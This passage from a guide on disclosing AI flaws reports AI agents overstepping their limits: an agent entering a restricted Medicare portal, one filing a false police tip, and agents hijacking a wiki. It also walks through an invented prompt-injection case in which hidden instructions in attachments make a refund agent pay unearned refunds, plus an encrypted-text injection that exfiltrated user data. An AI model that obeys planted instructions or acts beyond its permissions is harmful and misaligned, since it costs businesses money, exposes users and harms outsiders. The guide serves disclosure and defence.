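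FLARE-AI is meant to work with VEX, but the statuses that Longpre and colleagues mention, "exploited, investigating, remediated", don't match CISA's four. "Exploited" means that attackers have used a flaw, while CISA's "affected" means that they could. Someone would have to translate the statuses before a recipient's VEX software could use the report.

### SSVC: how urgent is it, and for whom?

Two companies can agree that a flaw affects them both and still have good reasons to respond at different speeds. CERT/CC's SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) has a separate decision table for each kind of organisation. Suppliers use the table in *Prioritizing Patch Creation* to decide how soon to write a fix, and deployers use the one in *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* to decide how soon to install it.

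| Supplier's questions | Deployer's questions |
|---|---|
| Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so? | Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so? |
| How useful is it to an attacker? | How exposed is our system? |
| How much control does the attacker gain? | Can an attacker automate the attack? |
| Could it endanger the public? | Could it hurt people or stop our organisation from doing its work? |

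Each table leads to one of four priorities. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means acting during regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting sooner, with overtime or staff from other projects if necessary. "Immediate" means using every available resource.

The same software flaw can have different priorities for its supplier and for each deployer. Suppose nobody has exploited a flaw and no attack is public. An attacker could automate an attack but would gain only a little from each victim, have limited control and endanger nobody's safety. The supplier's priority is "scheduled". A deployer can defer if it runs the software on a closed internal network and would suffer little from an attack. But if the system is open to the internet and a successful attack would stop the organisation from doing its work, the deployer's priority is "out-of-cycle".

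For the refund agent, both tables probably give a priority of "scheduled". Planting instructions in a document is a well-known method, anyone can submit a claim online, and each success costs the retailer one refund. If real fraudsters start using the attack, the priority becomes "out-of-cycle" for both companies.

"Scheduled" seems too slow for the retailer, which could have its staff handle these claims today. The tables rank flaws by urgency but don't account for how easy a remedy is, so an auditor shouldn't use them alone to set deadlines.

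### When the same test can pass and fail

VEX and SSVC come from a field in which a given version of a product usually either has a flaw or doesn't. An AI model, however, can resist a planted instruction on one attempt and follow it on the next. The two schemes would need four changes to handle such behaviour.

First, a statement needs a failure rate, along with the number of runs and a description of the tests. Even a perfect test result does not prove that a product is unaffected. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 400 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 attachments could expect seven or eight payments.

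Urgency should also depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

With the filter, *p* is 5%, so an attacker who sends 50 attachments has a 92% chance of at least one unearned refund. With human approval instead, *p* is 1% and the chance is about 40%. An attacker who learns from each attempt would do better. SSVC partly addresses this problem by including a low random chance of total control in its definition of "partial" impact, but CERT/CC doesn't say how low the chance has to be.

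Statements would also need an expiry condition. CERT/CC warns that updating a product or going back to an older version can bring back a flaw that a company had fixed. The risk is greater for a hosted model, whose behaviour can change while its name stays the same. A statement about an AI product should give the test date and lapse when the model, prompt or harness changes.

Finally, some of the questions assume an attacker, but no attacker is involved when a chatbot flatters its users or gives them the wrong voting deadline. For these flaws, the first question could be whether the failure has appeared in ordinary use or only in tests, and the question about automation could be replaced with how many users are likely to encounter the failure. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* encourages organisations to define their own decision points, so a company could make these changes without waiting for a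 new standard.

Random variation also affects triage. Suppose someone at the developer tries five of the refund agent's poisoned attachments, chosen at random. At a failure rate of 15%, there is a 44% chance that none reproduces the failure, and the developer may close the report as invalid. With 20 attachments, the chance falls to 4%. Evaluators should specify in the report how many attempts the recipient should make.

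### What to put in the report

The fields below combine what the developers in Longpre et al. asked for with what a recipient needs to choose a remedy. The first eight are the same for every recipient, and the last four vary.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Finding | What the system did and under what conditions, in one sentence |
| Configuration | Model and version, access channel, application version, prompts and safeguards if known, settings, place and date |
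| Expected behaviour | What the system should have done, and any policy it violated |
| How to reproduce it | The inputs, the steps, the number of attempts to make, and session identifiers |
| Failure rate | Failures, total runs and the interval |
| Harm | Who could suffer, how badly, and whether it has already happened |
| Suspected component | The evidence for it, and what nobody has tested |
| Other recipients | Who else has the report, and whether any of it is public |
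| Request | The change or information wanted from this recipient |
| Reason | Why this recipient is able to provide it |
| Reply date | When to answer, and when to act if the auditor can judge that |
| Measure of success | The result that would show that the change worked |

A separate request for each party is the main addition to a form like FLARE-AI's, which can convert a report into different formats but doesn't generate these requests. If three companies receive the same general description, each can reasonably assume that another will deal with it. Asking each company for something only it can do makes that assumption less reasonable.

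Keeping the facts in one shared part saves the auditor from correcting the same mistake three times, and it lets the companies discuss the problem using the same numbers. The text of working attacks should go in a separate file for the integrator and developer, who have to reproduce them. The retailer can stop the payments without seeing the attacks.

Auditors can't always request a specific change. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an AI evaluator, separates *security vulnerabilities*, which have a specific, feasible technical fix, from *behavioural flaws*, which include most of the problems Transluce finds in models' behaviour and safeguards. For example, an auditor usually can't tell a developer how to make a model less flattering. In such cases, it is better to ask for a result, such as a lower failure rate on a stated set of conversations, and let the developer choose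 the method.

### The report on the refund agent

This is how the report might look. The products, versions and dates are as invented as the measurements.

| Shared facts | 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding | The refund agent pays refunds that nobody is owed when a customer's attachment contains hidden instructions to do so. |
| Configuration | Refund agent 2.8, using model version 4.1 through the developer's API, in a test copy with the retailer's live prompt, refund rules and settings. Tested in Ireland on 9–11 November 2026. |
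| Expected behaviour | The agent should use attachments only as evidence about a claim, and pay only what the retailer's refund policy allows. |
| How to reproduce it | Submit attachments from the restricted file through the normal claims page. Choose at least 20 at random, because a smaller number may all fail to trigger a payment. The file also lists the session identifier of each run. |
| Failure rate | 60 of 400 runs, or 15% (95% interval 11.5% to 18.5%). Each run used a different attachment. |
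| Harm | The retailer could lose money. The test payments were simulated. Nobody has yet checked whether real customers have used this method. |
| Suspected component | The agent passes unfiltered attachments to the model and can pay without approval. A document filter reduced failures to 20 of 400, and human approval reduced them to 4 of 400. Another model and a new system prompt made no clear difference. We have not tested the model outside this agent or the effect of retraining it. |
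| Other recipients | The retailer, the integrator and the developer have this report. Only the integrator and developer have the restricted file. Nothing is public. |

**To the developer:** Please run the 400 attachments on model 4.1 without the refund agent's software, and tell us how often the model obeys the instructions in them. If it does, please train the next version to resist such instructions and give integrators its failure rate on these cases. Only you can retrain the model, and other companies may be using it to make payments that nobody checks. Please tell us by 30 November whether you have reproduced the problem and when you expect to have a better version. We would count the new version as a success if the same agent, with no filter or approval step, had a clearly lower failure rate.

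**To the integrator:** By 20 November, please add a step that lets staff approve each refund, and by 4 December, a document filter. You control the agent's code, so neither change has to wait for a new model. Before you release the filter, please measure how many honest claims it blocks. Please also warn your other customers who use this agent, and tell us which of your other products pass outside documents to a model. With the filter alone, the agent should fail in no more than about 5% of runs on the same attachments and still handle nearly all honest claims.

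**To the retailer:** From today, please have your staff handle every claim with an attachment. You can return these claims to the agent once the integrator has added the approval step, as long as a member of staff approves each payment. Please also search past claims with attachments for refunds that nobody was owed, since only you have those records. Please confirm by 17 November that the agent has stopped paying these claims, and tell all of us if you find any suspicious refunds.

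The retailer has the shortest deadline because it can stop the payments without changing any software. The developer has no deadline for a new version because the auditor doesn't know how long training will take. The deadlines are requests, since the report itself gives the auditor no power to enforce them.

The retailer's search could change the other companies' priorities. If the retailer finds real fraud, the flaw has been exploited, and the integrator's priority under SSVC rises from "scheduled" to "out-of-cycle". A report sent only to the developer would not have produced that information.

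### Do long forms deter reporters?

A form with 12 demanding fields may discourage people from reporting at all, and a short report is more useful than none. The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that too many required fields would reduce the number of submissions. This is plausible, but Longpre and colleagues did not measure FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and leave that to future research.

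A long form may also save the reporter time if it replaces many shorter ones. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

How much detail a report should require depends on who is reporting. A parent whose child has had a disturbing conversation with a toy should only have to say which toy it was, when the conversation happened and what the toy said, since the toymaker can look up the model and settings. An auditor who has spent days running 400 tests already has nearly everything in the table above, and writing it down adds perhaps an hour or two. FLARE-AI suits both because it requires only a few fields and makes the rest optional. Software can also fill in details such as the date and model version for either of them.

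AI has made it easy to produce reports that look convincing, which is a problem for recipients. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog examined 55 published software flaws from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had still reached the US government's official database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

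Adding fields wouldn't keep these reports out, since a language model can fill in 53 fields as easily as seven. It would mostly slow down honest people. Recipients need evidence they can check quickly, such as a session identifier that matches a conversation in their logs or a set of inputs they can run themselves. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a way to generate a link to the session automatically. With a button in the chatbot, a user could attach that link in one click, and the developer could confirm within minutes that the conversation took place.

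## Getting the report to the party that can act

A report can contain everything needed to fix a problem and still go to someone who can't fix it. Auditors have five main routes for reporting a finding, and they may need several of them when it concerns three companies, as the one about the refund agent does.

| Route | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to one company | One company can make the fix and has a working contact | The wrong team gets the report, or nobody replies |
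| Through a contract | The finder is a customer of the company that can make the fix | The supplier's other customers never hear about it |
| Through a coordinator | Many products share the flaw, or a company has no contact | The coordinator is slow or doesn't handle this kind of flaw |
| To a regulator | The law requires it, or the harm is serious | The regulator can't make the repair, and the company may become defensive |
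| To an affected outsider | The system has harmed or intruded on somebody who isn't a customer | Nobody has a clear duty to tell them, so they find out late |

### Directly to one company

Sending a report directly to the party that can act is usually fastest because nobody has to pass it on. OpenAI does this for flaws it finds in other companies' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer checks each finding, and the company then normally writes to the vendor in private. It usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may go to a national cybersecurity agency or the public if the vendor doesn't respond or seems unlikely to act.

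An auditor with an AI safety finding can work in the same order, as long as the company has somewhere to send it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 companies that sell AI products and found none at 96 of them (36%). They may have missed a few channels, but they checked at least three sources for each company, and an auditor in a hurry would probably check fewer.

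Only 48 of the companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each type:

| Type of flaw | Mentions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

(The paper also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination in places, but its own counts produce the figures above.)

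These percentages are easy to misread because each is based on only a few mentions. The 71% for prompt injection comes from ten acceptances, which is less than 4% of the 264 companies. For hallucination, one more company could double the figure.

The order of the list still makes sense. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that let an attacker reach data or take unauthorised actions, but they often exclude bad behaviour by the model itself. Google's policy says a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI's says problems with a model are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Those are fair reasons not to pay bounties, which reward problems that engineers can repair one at a time, but companies should still want the information.

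Piao and colleagues found eight companies, including OpenAI, that excluded AI issues from their main bounty programme but offered another channel for them, such as a form or an email address, without a reward. An auditor whose finding falls outside the bounty rules should look for such a channel before concluding that the company won't listen. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI issues in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI.

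The gap is widest for the failures the public hears about most. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents linked to these companies in the AI Incident Database, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41% figure. The policies date from August 2025 at the latest, so some will have changed since.

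For many safety findings, the developer has the best reporting channel. Only 8% of model providers in the sample had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms. The sample excluded businesses that only put a chatbot on their website, so it provides little evidence about deployers, who may well be harder to reach.

Auditors should also check whether a company promises not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% contained some form of this promise, compared with 18% of those that did not.

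#### The right company but the wrong team

disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on reporting security flaws, describes a case in which the choice of team matters. Adversa AI, a security firm, hid instructions for an AI agent inside encrypted text, which input filters couldn't read. The agent decrypted the text, trusted the result and sent the user's name, rough location and prompts to an attacker.

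Adversa reported this to xAI on 3 June 2026 and received an acknowledgement with no details or timetable. It wrote again on 4 and 10 August and had heard nothing more when it published on 20 August, eleven weeks after the first report.

Nobody outside xAI knows why it didn't reply. But Adversa said the fix belonged in the harness, and *Policy Pulse* warns that a company that sends every report labelled "AI vulnerability" to its model-safety team will send reports like this one to the wrong people. The auditor can reduce this risk by naming the suspected component in the subject line. For example, "Your agent follows instructions in decrypted text" is more likely to reach the right engineers than "AI safety issue".

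### Through a contract

An integrator or deployer that finds a failure often has a better way to report it than a public form. It may have an account manager at its supplier and a contract that sets a deadline for the supplier's reply. The supplier also has a commercial reason to answer a customer. This route suits failures that appear only with the customer's own data, which the customer may not want to send anywhere else.

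The drawback is that the information may go no further. A supplier can add a filter to one customer's account and leave every other customer exposed. Each company in a chain also adds a delay. If the retailer spends a week on the refund agent's problem before telling the integrator, and the integrator spends two weeks on it before telling the developer, the developer learns of the problem three weeks late, perhaps without receiving the poisoned attachments. Auditors should write to all three at once when they can.

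A contract can also keep the report from reaching the party that can act. An auditor hired by the retailer may have agreed to keep the results confidential. Before testing begins, the auditor should settle whether it may send findings to the integrator and the developer, because permission is much harder to get once the results are embarrassing.

Companies that buy AI can ask for a few terms that make this route work better:

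- a named contact for safety findings, and a deadline for the first reply
- a duty to pass findings on to the party that controls the faulty component
- notice when the model or its safeguards change
- permission to warn other affected companies.

A small toymaker probably can't get all of this from a large developer, but without anyone's agreement it can state on its website which AI services it uses and where to report flaws in them. That would save an outside tester from having to guess whose model is inside the toy. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either publish this information or forward relevant reports to the model's provider.

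### Through a coordinator

When many products share a flaw, a coordinator spares the reporter from having to find every affected company, which an outsider often can't do. A coordinator also helps when a company has no reporting channel of its own. CISA, the NSA and Japanese and Dutch agencies said in July 2026 guidance that a company can use an outside coordinator to replace or supplement its own programme, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026).

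Since 2020, CERT/CC had hosted VINCE, the main American system for handling software flaws, with funding from CISA. On 17 September 2026, CISA replaced it for its own work with VINCE-NT ("New Technology"), which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CERT/CC still accepts reports through the old system, but CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* warns that reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT after 17 November.

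Reporters therefore have to decide which party they want to act. FLARE-AI's designers connected it to VINCE, so anyone who uses that form and wants CISA's help should check that the report also reaches the new system.

VINCE-NT better supports cases that involve many parties, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). The platform also replaces the term "product" with "component", which suits AI rather well because one model can be a component of thousands of products.

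The system's scope suits AI less well. CISA describes VINCE-NT as a tool for flaws that may receive a CVE ID, the standard public number for a software flaw. In guidance to federal agencies, CISA says that flaws in web applications often don't qualify, because each service has its own configuration, though agencies should still fix them. A flaw in the refund agent, which runs with one retailer's prompt and settings, could easily be ineligible for the same reason. A model's tendency to flatter its users would fit the system even less well.

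So the best-established coordinators are set up for the flaws that companies already accept most readily. An auditor who finds that a popular model gives wrong voting deadlines may have to write separately to the developer and every large integrator. The Disclosure Coordination Center was meant to cover such flaws, but it is only a proposal, so it can't forward reports.

### To a regulator

Regulators usually can't repair an AI system, but they can demand answers from companies that would ignore an auditor. They can also compare reports from several companies and notice a common cause.

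The EU's AI Act has the most detailed routes. It calls the organisation that puts a model or system on the market a "provider", so the developer is the model's provider and the integrator is usually a "downstream provider". It reserves many duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those used to select job applicants or check whether people qualify for benefits. The *AI Office* is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. These are the articles that move information between the parties:

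| Article | Who tells whom | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | The developer tells integrators what its model can do and where its limits are, and keeps this up to date | Since August 2025, but August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| 55 | The developer of a model with "systemic risk", meaning one of the most capable, reports serious incidents and possible fixes to the AI Office | As for Article 53 |
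| 89 | An integrator can complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken the Act | Since August 2026 |
| 25 | The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers agree in writing on the information, access and help that the suppliers will give | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | The deployer of a high-risk system tells the provider and the authorities about serious incidents and risks, and stops using a system that presents such a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
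| 73 | The provider of a high-risk system reports serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days | In practice, probably the same dates |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 73 is in a separate chapter from Articles 25 and 26, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the rules that define those systems take effect.

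For now, the Act requires developers to give information to integrators but requires almost no reporting in the other direction. It doesn't yet require a deployer that discovers a dangerous failure in use to tell the integrator or developer. When that duty begins, it will cover only high-risk systems, so it probably won't cover the refund agent.

Most of the reporting duties also begin only after a *serious incident*: a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A test in which an agent fails 15% of the time isn't an incident. Article 26 will also require deployers to report a risk before it causes harm.

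Integrators may be able to use Article 89 to get a model fixed, but they have to explain in their complaint which rule the developer has broken. Saying that the model is easy to trick isn't enough. Auditors can't use this article unless they are also integrators, but Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act.

#### California and the Cyber Resilience Act

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to the state since January 2026. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers of software and connected devices to report security problems since 11 September, as *Policy Pulse* describes. The three duties now in force differ a good deal:

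| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU |
| What triggers a report | A serious incident | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises that risk | A flaw that attackers are already using, or a severe security incident |
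| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A national computer security team |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report later |

California's deadline is clearer than the AI Act's, but its triggers are narrower. A model that gives one person harmful medical advice could cause a serious incident under EU law without meeting California's definition. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the fastest reporting of the three, but it is about security, so it could cover an attacker listening to a child through an AI toy but not a toy that brings up sex on its own.

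California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the same office, so an auditor could report one. But the law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so an integrator using the same model may learn nothing from them.

A company that fears a fine may also hand the problem to its lawyers instead of its engineers. An auditor who mainly wants a fix should normally tell the company first or at the same time, unless the law requires otherwise or the company might destroy evidence.

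### To an affected outsider

AI agents can now cause trouble for people who never bought or used them. Two cases from 2026 show what happens when those people learn of the trouble late.

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

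The damage seems to have been small. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent opened non-public files, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached individual patients' records. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said that nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information.

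OpenAI could examine its own agent's records, but it was Services Australia that could close the hole in its website, search its own logs and check whether anyone else had got in the same way. It could do none of this until it knew there was something to look for. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised, so other agencies may have had the same problem.

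In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic found and reported this about two months later. The police had marked the tip as spam but called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A detective who took the tip seriously could have wasted time on a real murder case or suspected an innocent person, and only the police could have checked whether that had happened.

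Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other unintended actions on real websites. The company called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police could not have made that change, so both they and Anthropic had a role in responding.

Each delay consists of the time a company took to notice what its model had done and the time it then took to tell the victim. Better monitoring shortens the first part. A notification deadline shortens only the second, so a company that has to report within 24 hours of discovery can still tell the victim months after the incident if it doesn't check what its model has done.

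Sometimes the company does know about the problem. OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, as Nolan (2026) describes in Fortune. Reuters had strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI already knew about the attack.

The AI incident laws described above don't fill this gap. Reports under those laws go mainly to authorities, and neither the Medicare case nor the Philadelphia case, as publicly described, appears to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Privacy law may require a company to notify people whose personal data it exposes, but neither case seems to have involved such an exposure.

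Services Australia had already met a similar problem with other companies. Its data breach plans noted that it had no legal power to make third parties share information when a breach affected credentials it had issued, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Federal auditors recommended arrangements to give it timely notice. The plans covered things like stolen Medicare numbers, not AI agents, but there too the agency depended on another party choosing to notify it.

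A company whose agent has entered or misused an outside system should warn the owner as soon as it has good reason to think so, even if its own investigation isn't finished. The Cyber Resilience Act's staged deadlines are a good model, with a short warning first and details later. The first message needs only a few facts:

- when the agent was active, and from which network addresses or accounts
- which pages, files or forms it used
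- whether it copied, changed or sent anything
- whom the owner can call.

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and an agency may spend a day searching its logs for nothing. That seems better than finding out after twelve weeks, when some of the logs may no longer exist. If the owner has no security contact, the company can ask the national cybersecurity agency to pass the message on.

### When the recipient has no time to act

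All five routes assume that the recipient can read the report and act on it. The large number of software flaws that AI found in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption.

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system's kernel, called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* reports this and also describes cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. cURL stopped paying rewards because of worthless AI-written reports, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the junk had since stopped being a problem. The number of reports still rose, and more of them were valid. Stenberg expects this to make overload worse, since a maintainer can close a bad report but has to repair a real flaw.

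Coordinators are under the same pressure. At an August conference, a CISA official said the agency's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, well above the previous year's level (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). By then, GitHub had issued more than 7,000 CVE IDs in 2026.

Better sorting helps only up to a point. Suppose a project can handle 20 reports a week but receives 30. After 12 weeks, 120 reports are waiting, and a new one waits six weeks. If a coordinator removes 10 duplicates a week, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink. If half of the remaining 20 reports arrive with a usable patch that halves the work of handling each one, the project saves the equivalent of five reports a week and can clear the backlog in 24 weeks.

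#### Gold Eagle

In July, following an executive order in June, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War work on it with private companies. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that Gold Eagle takes in reports, helps to check them and removes duplicates, and that those that qualify become cases in VINCE. A month after that description appeared, CISA began moving its active cases to VINCE-NT.

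This deals with Torvalds's complaint about duplicates, at least for reports that go through Gold Eagle. Taking part is voluntary, and most people will probably keep writing to the maintainers first. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collects other doubts from security experts. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said that CERT/CC didn't have enough funding for the analysts such a programme needs, and that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a very attractive target for hackers.

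VINCE-NT may ease the first problem a little, because it automates part of publishing advisories and has better triage tools. But CISA's announcement describes improvements to the software and doesn't mention extra staff. The second problem remains regardless of where the database is.

Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a software security company, was more positive about using the clearinghouse to tell people about flaws and what they can do about them. That would help software users as well as maintainers. For example, the government may know that hostile hackers are targeting power companies, and could tell those companies which patch to install first.

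#### Sending less and doing more of the work

Finders can also reduce the load they create. The CVE Program is testing special rules for AI companies that report large numbers of flaws, with OpenAI and Anthropic as the first participants. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a person to validate each finding. The company must also provide reproducible evidence, check for duplicates, tell the supplier before the public, propose a fix where feasible, and answer reasonable questions about other possible fixes.

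One rule may be hard on volunteers. When a supplier doesn't issue its own CVE IDs, the AI company can publish a record of the flaw if nobody else has done so within 72 hours. Under the rules, the company should also avoid exposing unpatched flaws, so it shouldn't treat the 72 hours as a deadline for the repair. But a volunteer who is away for a long weekend could miss the whole period.

The same habits suit AI safety findings, because developers and integrators have limited staff too. Suppose an auditor has 500 conversations in which a model gives dangerous advice, and 450 of them use the same trick. The developer needs one report about that trick, with the 450 conversations attached as test cases, and a second report about whatever the other 50 have in common. If the auditor sends 500 separate reports, the developer's staff have to group them before they can start on a fix.

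## Checking the fix, and what to do when none comes

A company that receives a good flaw report may reply that it has fixed the problem. The auditor who found the flaw is usually well placed to check this, because they already have the test. But rerunning that test can make a weak fix look strong.

### How to retest

In the invented refund case, the integrator received all 400 poisoned attachments, so its engineers could have built a filter that recognises those 400 and little else. A retest needs attachments that use the same kind of trick but that the company has never seen. Someone who knows how the filter works should write some of them, since a determined fraudster will eventually work it out too.

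Apart from the fix, everything should stay the same: the model version, prompt, settings and scoring. Scoring is easy to overlook. After outside researchers criticised IBM's software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, IBM released a new version and reported its error rate for darker-skinned women as 3.46%. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted them all.

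The new cases may also be easier than the old ones, so the auditor should run them on the old version too. If the old version fails much less often on the new cases than it did on the old ones, the new attachments are less convincing, and that accounts for part of the apparent improvement.

The auditor also has to send honest claims through the new version and count how many it blocks or delays.

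### What a clean result proves

The rule that *n* clean runs put the 95% upper bound near 3/*n* comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* is approximately 3/*p*. It takes 300 clean runs to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

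The bound applies only to the kind of case tested, so three thousand clean runs with English attachments are little evidence about attachments in Polish.

### The end of the refund case

The integrator has now released version 2.9 of the refund agent, with both the document filter and the approval step. The auditor sends it 400 new poisoned attachments, and 3 of them lead to a payment. The old version fails on the new attachments about as often as on the original ones, so the new ones are not easier.

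The measured failure rate is 0.75%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.2%. The formula from the swap tests doesn't work well with so few failures. It would give an interval from −0.1% to 1.6%, which includes impossible values and understates the upper bound, so the auditor uses an exact calculation instead. (The 3/*n* rule puts the whole 5% allowance for error at one end, while this interval splits it between two. Calculated like the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound would be 1.9%.)

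The auditor also sends 200 valid claims, and 12 of the refunds (6%, with an interval from about 3% to 10%) arrive at least a day late. In each case, the filter had removed a genuine receipt and staff had to ask the customer for it again.

Whether these delays are acceptable depends on how many poisoned claims fraudsters send. Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 honest claims with attachments a month, and fraudsters send 100 poisoned ones. The new version prevents about 14 bad refunds and delays about 600 good ones, which looks like a poor trade-off. If fraudsters send 5,000, it prevents about 710 bad refunds and still delays about 600 good ones.

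The retailer should make this decision because it has the best information on both numbers, and it loses money on bad refunds and customers' goodwill when refunds are late. The auditor can supply the measurements, and the integrator can estimate what a more precise filter would cost. Customers waiting for refunds have no say, so the retailer should at least keep to any legal or advertised time limit.

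A deployer is a much worse judge when other people bear the harm. FoloToy shouldn't make the final decision about how often a teddy bear may talk to a child about sex. That limit should come from the law or from a safety standard the company didn't write.

#### Testing again after each update

This result no longer applies once the model, prompt or harness changes, and the developer is still working on a new version of the model. A full retest after every update would be expensive, but a smaller test can catch most serious problems. The integrator could run 100 poisoned attachments after each update and repeat the full test if four or more lead to a payment. This check would almost certainly detect a return to a 15% failure rate, and it would detect a rise to 5% about three times in four. If the failure rate had not changed, the check would trigger an unnecessary full test less than 1% of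 the time.

### Why fixes to a model are often partial

A programmer can often find the lines of code that cause an ordinary software flaw, change them and confirm that the flaw is gone. A flaw in a model is harder to identify precisely, as CSET notes, because the model's behaviour comes from training data rather than from code written line by line.

The developer usually corrects the behaviour by training the model on examples of the right response. This makes the right response more likely for those examples and similar requests. A request in another language, or one hidden in an unusual file format, may be different enough to get the old response. More training can reduce the remaining failures but may create new ones, such as refusing to process any invoice containing the words "pay now".

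A developer should therefore report the failure rate before and after a fix, instead of announcing that the flaw is closed. CSET recommends that people who disclose machine learning flaws emphasise limiting the harm more than patching the flaw, and that they inform users and their security staff as well as vendors. That advice is several years old but still fits the refund agent, because the retailer could protect itself weeks before anyone changed the model.

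#### Copies of open weights

A developer can't alter copies of open weights that people have already downloaded, so it has to release the fix as a new file. Anyone who keeps using the old file keeps the flaw. A company that fine-tuned the old version also keeps the flaw until it repeats the fine-tuning on the new version, and it then has to retest because its own training may undo part of the fix.

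Users of Windows XP had to take more care once Microsoft stopped supporting it, and CSET compares such old software to machine learning systems that vendors can't or won't patch. A developer can help users take that care by listing the affected versions, publishing the failure rates of the old and new versions, and releasing a filter that works with either. Websites that offer the old version for download can add a warning.

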